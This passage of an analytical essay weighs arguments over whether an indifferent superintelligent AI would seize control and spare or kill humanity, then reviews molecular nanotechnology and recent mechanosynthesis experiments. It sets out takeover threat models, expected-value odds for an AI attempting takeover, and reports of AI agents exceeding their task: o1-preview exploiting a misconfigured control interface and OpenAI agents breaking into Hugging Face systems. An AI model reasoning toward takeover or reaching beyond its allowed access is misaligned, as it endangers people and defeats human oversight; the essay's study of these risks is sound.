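- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control in an existential catastrophe.

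Bostrom states Goal Realization in his definition and infers Goal Pursuit from it. Thorstad objects that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even larger. Most people want to be paid, few would rob a bank, and very few seek control of the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people would find world domination unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

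But an indifferent AI wouldn't have the values that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. It might care about other things, but not about the people it would be taking power from. So the comparison is a much better objection to the claim that intelligent agents in general would seize power than to the claim that an indifferent one would. Thorstad can answer that nobody has shown that developers are likely to build an AI with so little concern for people, which is the dispute over premise 1.

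Even so, a bank robber with no conscience still has to think about the guards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an indifferent AI expects to produce 100 units of whatever it values if it works peacefully, 1,000 if it seizes control, and none if it tries and people stop it. If p is its chance of success, seizing control has the higher expected score when

p × 1,000 > 100

So the AI would attempt a takeover at any odds better than 10 per cent. If peaceful work would bring it 900 units, it would need odds better than 90 per cent. The calculation ignores harm to people but depends heavily on what the AI could get without a takeover. Goal Realization is true in both cases, since control would always help. Whether the AI would try to take control depends on its odds of success and its payoff from peaceful work, and instrumental convergence doesn't establish either.

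Thorstad also denies that the theorem of Turner and colleagues closes the gap. He first objects that it supports the wrong premise. If an AI were already trying to disempower humanity, the theorem would help explain why people couldn't turn it off, but it doesn't explain why the AI would try. In Turner's sense, an agent can seek power to benefit humanity or save the whales. Thorstad accepts that the argument would succeed if agents regarded disempowering everyone as necessary to avoid shutdown. People control the off-switch, so an indifferent AI would have some reason to take it from them. But it might have less drastic ways to stay on, such as being useful, and it would need a further reason to disempower everyone instead.

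He next objects to the counting. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are still three others, the calculation that gave 3/4 now gives a 97 per cent chance that the agent's best state is in Dreamland. Either designers could make AIs safe by building them a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike and value them similarly. If the agent would do that, the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

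The theorem is hard to defend against this objection because its result depends on how someone has divided the world into states. The objection is weaker against Omohundro's argument. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would avoid Dreamland because there are no paperclips there, however many states it contains. But this reasoning depends on a particular goal, so it can't show that nearly all goals would lead an AI to seek power.

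Thorstad's last objection is that agents act on the rewards they have, whatever they would do if those rewards were reassigned. An agent that values shutdown at 10 and the other three states at 6, 3 and 1 will shut itself down, even though 18 of the 24 ways to assign those values would have led it to continue. The other assignments matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. For example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way, and adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make it more likely. He expects a superintelligence with a reasonable capacity for moral learning, trained on reasonable data, to be in a similar position.

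Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect that one without bad incentives may be hard to find. Thorstad's reply is persuasive about AIs that have learned decent values, but the argument concerns an AI that hasn't. Still, an AI that doesn't care about people needn't have random goals. Its designers might have failed to make it care about human welfare but succeeded in training it to accept shutdown.

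### What follows if nobody knows the AI's goals?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow investigates how a hypothetical superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, would choose if her desires were random. If Sia commits to a complete plan in advance, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. He does find that she is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping her present desires, and making choices that lead to more choices later. But these biases may be very small, because he counts a choice as favoured if it is even slightly more likely than it would be in a random draw. He concludes that they support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

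An AI can favor having further choices without favoring its own survival. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Far more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so, other things being equal, she will probably play. Thorstad, following Gallow, adds that getting rid of people might reduce an AI's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

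But Gallow's result about pairs of plans is compatible with a strong tendency in first steps. If 100 plans are each equally likely to be the best one for an AI with unknown goals, and 90 of them begin by acquiring better tools, there is a 90 per cent chance that the best plan begins that way. Defenders of instrumental convergence are usually making this kind of claim about early moves. Whether the claim is true depends on whether the world offers that many good plans that start with tools, and on how much those plans leave to chance. Reasoning about random desires alone can't settle this.

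In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea. He treats power as the range of prospects an agent can bring about, where a prospect is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. He doesn't favour any outcome in advance or rule out any set of preferences, and assumes only that the agent maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes. If one position offers every prospect that another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the agent's prospects in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept a small enough risk to get it.

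But in most real choices, each option closes off something that another leaves open. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 expects a score of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. So predicting which position an agent would choose requires knowing something about its goals, and Tarsney proves that every complete ranking of positions by power has this problem.

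The problem matters less if an AI has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can offer an expected-utility maximiser more, whether its goals are easy or hard to satisfy, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney expects this to tempt most such agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large. He thinks instrumental convergence might predict very little in a world of many strong rivals, where pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

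This gives defenders a way to answer Thorstad's point that people who want a salary rarely want to control the world. Others can usually still punish a person who gains a little more power, so people may be moderate partly because total control is never really achievable for them. It might be achievable for a superintelligence. But that makes premise 2 depend on premises 4 and 5, because the AI would have a strong reason to seek total control only if it had the means to take it and could do so before anyone stopped it.

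Tarsney doesn't argue that real AIs will have anything like random goals, and he allows that an AI might be averse to seeking power. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. If everyone in a group of friends would accept anyone else's choice of pizza toppings, each has absolute power over the pizza. But if people and an indifferent AI wanted different things, they would be less accommodating, so the AI could gain power over some outcomes only by taking it from people.

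### Would modest goals be safe?

The paperclip maximizer always has a use for more resources because its goal has no upper limit. An AI that wanted exactly 1,000 paperclips would need very little to make them, but it might then try to maximize the probability that it had made them. It could always raise that probability a little by recounting the paperclips, guarding them, and keeping away anyone who might take one. Tarsney's easily pleased agents want power for much the same reason, as protection against the few outcomes they would hate.

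Still, the limit raises the chance of success an AI would need for a takeover to be worthwhile. If the AI is 99.9 per cent sure of getting its paperclips when it behaves, and would lose them all in a failed attempt, it should seize control only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure of success. This gives people a good deal of protection against an AI they could plausibly defeat, but much less against a superintelligence that could take control at almost no risk.

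Designers could instead try to build an AI that stops at "good enough". In the example with shutdown and three other states, suppose that each state independently has a 90 per cent chance of being good enough, and that the agent doesn't care how much better than that a state is. The theorem still holds, because continuing is strictly better in about 10 per cent of cases and shutdown in only about 0.1 per cent. But in the remaining 90 per cent or so, the agent has no reason to prefer either. However, an indifferent AI of this kind would also have no reason to reject a harmful plan if that was the first adequate one it found.

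Some goals work directly against growth. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible. These goals are exceptions to instrumental convergence, but they don't sound very useful, and their exact wording would matter. An AI that minimised only its own use of resources might get other systems to do the work, like Omohundro's AI that builds a second program to get around its restrictions. Giving an AI a limited task also doesn't guarantee that it will use limited methods. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in pursuit of a test objective.

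Short-term goals also weaken the argument. Suppose the agent at the fork has to pass through a corridor before it can reach A, B or C, and cares only about its next reward. It then compares shutdown only with the corridor. With rewards drawn as before, the chance that continuing is optimal falls from 3/4 to 1/2, so the agent is no more likely to avoid shutdown than to choose it. Turner and colleagues find the same for completely short-sighted agents in their own example. An AI like this wouldn't spend years accumulating power. But people will also want AIs that can carry out long and complicated plans, and Tarsney expects developers to build increasingly agentic systems because they could be enormously valuable.

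A short-term goal would give an AI less reason to acquire power, but also less reason to spare people if it were already powerful. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models an indifferent AI that wants what people produce. A patient AI has reason to leave them with something, because people it has ruined will produce less for it to take later. The worst outcome in the model occurs only if people can't punish the AI or escape to a rival, and the AI cares little about the future.

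## Would it leave people alive because sparing them costs little?

Thompson's AI has a reason to leave people something because it can use what they produce. An AI with no such use for people would lack that reason, though it might also seem to have no reason to bother them, since it could mine asteroids elsewhere in an enormous solar system. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an indifferent AI would still kill everyone, because people and other living things are usable matter and energy, its projects would take away the conditions they need to live, and people might build a rival to it.

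### Matter, heat and rivals

Soares quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else", but he says more about energy. He recalls calculating years earlier that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day. If that holds for the whole planet, burning all life on Earth would give about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days. That could speed up an AI's early projects, if it had machines to do the harvesting. The Sun puts out the same amount in about 0.4 milliseconds, but Soares replies that the AI could use both sunlight and life, since harvesting life would be worthwhile whenever it yielded more energy than it used.

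Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who disputed the post in its comments, finds it more plausible that people would die as a by-product of rapid industrial growth. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The power a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so

new temperature = old temperature × (1 + h)^(1/4)

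Here h is the extra heat as a fraction of the sunlight Earth already absorbs, and the old temperature is about 255 kelvin, the average at which the planet radiates. Before any feedbacks, Earth warms by about 6 °C if h is 0.1 and by about 48 °C if h is 1. Even 6 °C of warming would require roughly 600 times as much energy as humanity uses today. A human economy is a long way from using that much, but an industry whose machines build more machines would get there in a little over nine doublings from today's level.

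An AI could avoid heating Earth by moving its industry into space, but there it might block the Sun. A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical shell or swarm of collectors that captures all of a star's light. One built inside Earth's orbit would freeze the planet. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) treats the Sun itself as raw material for computers, because it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. An AI that took the Sun apart would have to light Earth artificially to keep it habitable.

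The argument about rivals is different because a possible rival would give the AI a reason to act against people deliberately. Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if people alone couldn't. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent it. Carl Shulman, the co-author of Fox's paper on benevolence, replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every person, and that running them would take little energy compared with keeping the person alive. This is a good reply if the AI already controls everything. But a weaker AI that is still unsure of winning might find it safest to kill people, as Christiano agrees.

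### The price of Earth's sunlight

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a small disc. If R is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, the share of the Sun's light that it intercepts is

πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Some optimists conclude that a superintelligence would hardly notice the loss and so would leave Earth alone.

Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that the fraction of the Sun's energy that reaches Earth, applied to Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, is about $77, and that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he is rich. An AI that left a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth would have slightly less energy for its other goals, and it would gain nothing in return if none of its goals involved anything on Earth.

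Keeping people alive could take far less energy than keeping the planet as it is. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. On Arnault's scale, that is less than a twentieth of a cent. This estimate leaves out the energy lost in growing food and the energy needed for everything else people need. Yudkowsky uses the figure to argue that the size of the solar system is irrelevant, because an AI that wanted to keep people alive could easily do so with a fraction of Earth's sunlight, and a larger system would give an AI that didn't want to no more reason to spare them.

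The main drawback of sparing people might be delay, if an AI had to build more slowly to keep Earth habitable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping people alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. For an AI planning a billion years ahead, a month is about one part in 12 billion of that time. Christiano likewise guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources.

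Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay noticed that Arnault is an awkward example. One estimated that he has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. Another imagined that Arnault had taken over your company, which made $77 a year, and that you asked him to keep paying you that much so you wouldn't starve. He might well agree. Yudkowsky answers that he meant only that people don't spend even small sums on goals they have no interest in. If Arnault spent $77 on one random goal after another, he would run out of money before he reached three billion goals, and yours probably wouldn't be among those he funded.

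Yudkowsky is right that a strictly indifferent AI wouldn't spare people just because doing so would take few resources. It's easier to act on a motive when little is needed, but the AI would still have to have the motive. The commenters' examples work because Arnault, like most people, does care a little about others.

The argument also depends on some AI wanting all the sunlight, rather than stopping at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky expects competition to produce one. He says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI asked its model o1-preview to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text. A fault in the test system kept the program from starting, but the model found a misconfigured control interface and used it to start a new copy with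 a command that printed the text. This is reasonable evidence that training on hard problems makes a model persistent, but much weaker evidence that such a model would want unlimited energy, since o1-preview was still pursuing the one task OpenAI had set it.

### Would a little concern be enough?

If sparing people takes a billionth of an AI's resources, a very slight preference for their survival could be enough for it to spare them. Christiano thinks the dispute should be about whether an AI would have such a preference. A trillionth of humanity's resources is, by his estimate, $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects AIs to have similarly messy preferences, and sees many ways for one to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that made it. He could accept that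 the chance of it caring is as low as 50 per cent, but not 10 per cent.

An AI that cares slightly about people isn't indifferent, so Christiano is disputing premise 1. Soares replied that his post was only about what an utterly indifferent AI would do. Christiano accepts that such an AI might kill people for their resources, but thinks this is less likely than other ways for people to die after an AI takeover.

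Soares has a separate reason to doubt that slight concern would help. He believes that making a very capable AI care even a tiny bit, in a lasting way, would be almost as hard as aligning it completely. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care about something rather like humans, but he expects that such an AI would build an improved imitation of them and let the real humans die. *Niceness is unnatural* supports his view by arguing that human kindness has many specific details, which would probably be different in a very different mind.

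This is a serious problem if the AI values some human feature, such as smiling, because it could produce more of that feature without us. It is less of a problem if the AI has learned to leave existing creatures alone. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that an AI trained on human culture might respect others' boundaries, even if it would never have chosen to create humans. Nobody knows which kind of concern training would produce in a superintelligence, and one that cared only a little about people could have either.

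An AI's weak preferences could also include harming people. Wei Dai, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its desires to protecting weak creatures couldn't devote another trillionth to watching its enemies suffer. He thought he might prefer death to whatever such an AI decided to do with people.

Greenblatt describes several cases in which an AI's slight wish to keep people alive would not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered to it. Several AIs might be racing each other, so that none could risk slowing down. Or an AI might simply never get around to it, as human organisations often neglect tiny priorities. He guesses there is about an 85 per cent chance that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motive to spare people, and that small motives would be insufficient about 20 per cent of the time. Together,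 these guesses give roughly a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is enough.

Christiano considers war between AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Building a few days faster barely changes the total resources available, but it could decide which AI gets them, so an AI that slowed down to spare people could lose those resources to a rival. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive lead too quickly for long wars over resources. If he is right, the winner could spare people without risking its lead, but it would still need a reason to do so.

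### Could people be worth keeping?

Some proposed reasons for sparing people don't require the AI to care about anyone. Shulman mentions trade, scientific value, and uncertainty about how other powerful beings would respond. A commenter called avturchin develops the last reason in a reply to Yudkowsky, arguing that an AI that might one day meet other superintelligences would want them to trust it. Sparing its creators would take few resources and would show that it is loyal to those who helped it. Another commenter objected that other AIs might not care how it treats creatures that can't retaliate. Even if they did, the AI might need to keep only a few people alive. For scientific purposes, detailed records might be enough.

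The case for trade usually rests on comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
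| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they exchange 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but both countries save time.

The calculation assumes that Sylvania's workers stay alive whatever they earn. Suppose an AI could do a person's daily work for the equivalent of 0.1 kilowatt-hours of energy, all expenses included. It would pay a person no more than that for the work, but a body running on 100 watts needs 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. The highest wage would therefore cover about 4 per cent of the energy the person needs from food. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no law of economics guarantees enough jobs for everyone or pay above a given level. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after the car arrived, but their numbers fell dramatically.

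Thompson replies that an AI's time may be too valuable to spend on mundane work. If it could be designing nanomachines, it might do better to let people make the zinc. That would hold while processing power was scarce. Once the AI could easily build more, it would compare the resources needed for another machine with those needed to support a person. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that it would then make more sense to use people's food and energy to run AI labour.

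Trade also depends on the AI having some reason not to steal. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that comparative advantage will make an AI trade with people whose property is already safe, but does nothing to protect the property. Thompson's model tries to fill this gap by making theft costly in the long run. His AI taxes people instead of taking everything when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

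S is what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, s is what it gets each later year from the people it has ruined, and T is what it gets each year if it taxes people instead. The discount factor δ again measures patience, here from one year to the next. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI taxes people when δ is at least 2/3.

But Thompson assumes that T is greater than s. Suppose the AI could remove the people and earn 50 a year by using machines on their land. Then s would be 50 and the condition would become 50δ ≥ 60, which even the most patient AI could not meet. So patience protects people only if they are more productive than whatever could replace them.

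Thompson also considers an AI with only one chance to steal. People could refuse to produce more than they needed to live on until it paid them in advance. If the AI found this unprofitable, it would ignore them, and they would get by at subsistence level. But if its industry was heating the planet or blocking the Sun, they would die even if it ignored them. Thompson suggests that people might bribe such an AI to do less damage, but they would again need to have something it wanted.

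### Survival without control

People could survive and still permanently lose control of the future, which counts as a catastrophe under premise 3. Thompson's taxpayers are an example. He also applies his model to slavery, arguing that a patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if this made them more productive. So an argument that an AI would keep people alive may refute the prediction of extinction but not the prediction of catastrophe.

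Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. He guesses that if it happened, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, with about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. These estimates include deaths from industrial growth, from the takeover itself and, less probably, from AIs actively wanting people dead. He calls the topic very speculative, and doesn't think moderate disagreements about the numbers should much change what anyone does, because he thinks losing power would be terrible even if everyone lived.

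Shulman thinks the difference matters a good deal for what researchers tell the public, because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He compares overstating the chance of death to a climate activist's claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares answered that he does expect people to die, and thinks an AI is unlikely to merely confine them to the solar system with primitive technology. Shulman replied that survivors might not face even those limits, since an AI would need few resources to let them have advanced technology and room beyond the solar system. They would still depend on the AI continuing to allow it.

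## Is molecular nanotechnology possible?

Nobody has built molecular nanotechnology, the standard example of the physical means in premise 4. Defenders argue that living cells already come close. Critics answer that a version made of diamond or a similar material would have problems with chemistry and heat that cells avoid by working in water. Experiments published since 2025 bear on whether moving a molecule mechanically is enough to make a chosen chemical bond at a chosen place, which is one part of this dispute.

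### Drexler's proposal

The engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the idea of molecular nanotechnology to a wide audience in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined programmable molecular machines, called assemblers, that would build almost any stable structure by holding reactive molecules in position. An assembler that could build another assembler would be a replicator. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) analysed the parts such machines would need, such as gears, bearings, arms and computers. Drexler chose designs that he could analyse easily at the time, so his computers used sliding diamond rods instead of electronics. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of a gear with about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in a molecule of haemoglobin.

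The building method is mechanosynthesis, in which a tool carries a reactive fragment to a chosen site and presses it there until a bond forms. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random, and the chemist chooses conditions that favour the right reactions. The supplement compares this to making a LEGO model by shaking a bag of bricks. When the tool used in mechanosynthesis pulls away, the fragment stays behind only if its bond to the tool breaks before its new bond to the surface does, and before the surface itself breaks.

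Replication matters because a single tool could make almost nothing. A machine weighing a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a small bacterium, would contain about 50 billion atoms if it were made of carbon. A tool that placed two atoms every second would take about 800 years to build it. Replicators could build and run as many tools as their materials and energy allowed, and they wouldn't have to roam freely. Drexler later emphasised fixed factories supplied with prepared chemicals, and an AI that controlled such factories could use them to build more.

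### The argument from biology

Algae are solar-powered replicators about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Many strains double in ten to twenty hours, and one recently developed strain takes just over two hours. Inside them, ribosomes read genetic instructions and join amino acids into proteins. Other molecular machines in living things include ATP synthase, which makes the cell's fuel using a rotor that turns as protons flow through it, and kinesin, which hauls cargo along fibres inside cells at up to 200 steps a second. So self-replicating molecular machinery is certainly possible in some form.

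The supplement calls ribosomes biology's version of a universal factory. This is an exaggeration, because ribosomes can make only proteins, but proteins can help make other materials, such as bone and wood. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a designer could use proteins to build small tools out of stronger materials, then use those tools to build better ones.

They expect the results to outdo biology because biology uses weak materials. Breaking the bond between two carbon atoms takes about half a billionth of a billionth of a joule. By the supplement's estimate, the forces that fold proteins are at least ten times weaker, and possibly hundreds or thousands of times.

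Yudkowsky and Soares argue that stronger machinery could be possible even though nothing has evolved it, because evolution can reach a design only through a series of small changes that are each useful. Suppose a new structure needs five genes, and each is present in 10 per cent of a population. If the genes are independent, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, so evolution can hardly favour the combination. As far as they know, freely rotating wheels have evolved only three times, all at the molecular scale, although they are extremely useful there. An arm that places atoms would be useless until it was complete. This explains well why better designs might exist that evolution never found, but it doesn't establish that any particular design would work.

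For many years Yudkowsky put the point about materials more bluntly, saying that proteins are held together by something like static cling rather than by covalent bonds, the strong bonds in which atoms share electrons. Scientists objected that covalent bonds run along every protein chain, and that some proteins, such as the keratin in horn, have many covalent links between chains too. Yudkowsky replied that a material fails at its weakest points, so a frame of steel beams joined with sticky tape is only as strong as the tape. He withdrew one version of the claim because the covalent links in wood are a clear counterexample.

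He is right that diamond is far stronger than flesh, but a replicator may not need that kind of strength. An ordinary diamond is hard but brittle, and bone often resists cracking better. Weak bonds are also useful. They let an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a reaction, grip a molecule and then release it, whereas a tool that grips with a covalent bond has to break that bond to let go. A cell can also break a damaged protein into amino acids and reuse them, which would be much harder with a damaged piece of diamond.

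A calculation can also show that a product is physically possible without showing how to make it. In 1998 Robert Freitas, who studies medical uses of nanotechnology, designed an artificial red blood cell. It would be a pressure vessel one micron across, made of diamond or sapphire-like crystal, that stored gas at 1,000 atmospheres. He calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. The supplement uses the design to show how far biology is from physical limits, but acknowledges that this exact design might well not work and that nobody knows how to build it.

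### Smalley's fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. The two men published an exchange of letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview from a cryonics publication, divides Smalley's objection into two parts. The "fat fingers" problem was that a reaction involves many atoms at once, and there isn't room for enough tools to control them all. The "sticky fingers" problem was that a tool holding a reactive fragment might not be able to release it in the right place.

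Drexler replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. His tools would position a reactive group already bonded to them, and the geometry of the approach would determine which reaction took place. Smalley then argued that such precise control of a reaction would require something very like an enzyme. Enzymes work in water, and he doubted that machines based on them could make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. When Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, Smalley said simply pushing two molecules together along a few directions would not make them react as desired.

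Yudkowsky thinks that Smalley made up an unworkable approach and then refuted it. This criticism is fair for Smalley's argument about fingers, but his last objection addressed Drexler's actual proposal. In 2003, neither he nor Drexler had experiments that could settle it.

The US National Research Council considered the proposal in a 2006 review of the government's nanotechnology programme. It accepted that theorists could make calculations about such systems, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions the systems would be able to perform, or their speed, error rate or efficiency. It recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experimental demonstrations. Both enthusiasts and sceptics could accept this assessment of the evidence.

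### Heat, air and water

Later critics have examined the chemistry in more detail. Heat spreads so quickly over tiny distances that a molecular machine couldn't keep one part hot enough to melt while the parts around it stayed cool, so it couldn't work like a 3D printer that squeezes out melted plastic. Metal surfaces react with air and water, so a machine that built a metal part by adding atoms in the open would probably end up with oxide all the way through.

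Heat also makes every tool shake. If a tool behaves like a spring of stiffness k, its tip typically strays from its intended position by

σ = √(k_B T / k)

Here T is the temperature above absolute zero and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. At room temperature (300 K), a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. A tool a hundred times floppier strays by 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of the bond. So critics are right that a soft, protein-like arm couldn't put atoms in the right place just by moving to it. This is one reason Drexler wanted stiff materials such as diamond. Cooling the tool to 4 K would also reduce the straying to about a ninth of its room-temperature value, according to this formula, which ignores quantum effects.

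The carbon fragments needed to build diamond would react with water, air and any nearby enzymes, so diamond has to be built in a vacuum. But a machine that got its raw materials from air would have to bring in gas from outside and constantly pump out whatever leaked in. Small dry parts also tend to stick together. Water would let them move, but it would ruin the diamond chemistry. Since there is no known way to take diamond apart atom by atom at low temperatures, a machine with a diamond shell might also have trouble opening it to grow or divide.

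A self-replicating system could divide the work among different machines. A chemical plant could supply purified ingredients to a cold vacuum chamber where other machines put them in place, much as chip factories already combine very different environments. Such a system couldn't live in the wild, and it might copy itself more slowly than algae do, but it could make things that algae can't. Some critics argue that a replicator would need flexible enzymes to get energy and raw materials from its surroundings, and ribosomes to make the enzymes, which would leave it as an ordinary cell with some useless mechanical arms. That argument is much stronger against a microscopic diamond replicator living on its own than against a factory.

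Yudkowsky partly changed his position after critics pointed out that nobody knew how to build diamond mechanically. He mostly stopped talking about "diamondoid" bacteria and began to speak of "covalently bonded" ones. This confused people, since real bacteria are full of covalent bonds, but he meant machines with strong bonds where cells have weak ones. He also argues that an engineer can change several parts of a design at once, so a problem that is fatal to one design needn't be fatal to all of them. That is true, and even some people who think diamond replicators are very unlikely expect that something more capable than bacteria is possible. But he doesn't specify a machine that critics could examine.

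### From diamond to silicon

In the early 2000s, Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started a project to build a diamond "nanofactory". They hoped to have commercial ones by 2030. Nearly all of the project's published work was theoretical. In one set of simulations, a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface failed four times out of five with germanium atoms at its tip and every time with silicon. Pulling the carbon back off the surface took less energy than leaving it there, which is Smalley's sticky-fingers problem. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool worked reliably.

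The physicist Philip Moriarty, a sceptic who thought the idea deserved a test, led the only experimental group. His team at the University of Nottingham began work in 2008 and gave up on diamond after ten months, with only a few poor images of its surface. A microscope tip damaged on silicon can usually be repaired on the spot, but when diamond damaged the tip, the team had to move it to a metal sample to repair it, then move it back. They switched to silicon and flipped pairs of surface atoms mechanically. Little further work was done on diamond, and by 2023 the field appeared largely inactive. Moriarty said that year that nobody had yet used a microscope tip to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

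The recent results come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that has published papers co-written by Freitas and Merkle. In 2025 it described molecules that could stand upright on a surface and act as tools. Later that year, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) reported a way around the problem of damaged and poorly understood tips. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures the tiny current between them. The exact arrangement of atoms at the tip is often unknown and can change during the experiment. Barrera and colleagues replaced the tip with a silicon probe that ends in a flat, clean crystal, and scattered tall molecules on the surface below. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip that produces an image of the probe. The same molecule can then react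 with the probe, and the team can use a fresh molecule to inspect the result.

Each tool molecule has a rigid cage with three legs that attach to the surface. Two carbon atoms sit at the top, under a protective iodine atom. Removing the iodine with a voltage leaves the exposed carbon highly reactive. In the first test, the team lined up this carbon with a chosen hydrogen atom on the probe, set the voltage to zero and brought the two together until the hydrogen moved to the carbon.

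Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, went on to add atoms. They worked at 4 K in an extremely good vacuum, on silicon with a protective layer of hydrogen. They removed two neighbouring hydrogen atoms to leave a pair of reactive sites. Then they repeatedly moved an uncapped tool towards the sites and back, going 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time and taking an image after each attempt. When the image changed, they switched to a new tool molecule to check whether the two carbon atoms had stayed on the surface.

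By repeating this, they arranged nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms, in the shape of an X. They also placed one pair on top of another, which formed a new carbon–carbon bond and a chain of four atoms, the longest they made. A sequence of four transfers produced two such chains side by side.

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used bare silicon without the protective hydrogen or the prepared sites. The original tool left its carbon behind only about half the time, and it often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. So the team built a tool for removing silicon. The new tool has shorter legs and holds the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which binds the pair more strongly than the original germanium atom did.

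| Operation | Successes | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair at a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% | Cowie and colleagues |
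| Leave a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool, at 4 K | 63 of 63 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |
| The same at 77 K | 100 of 100 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |

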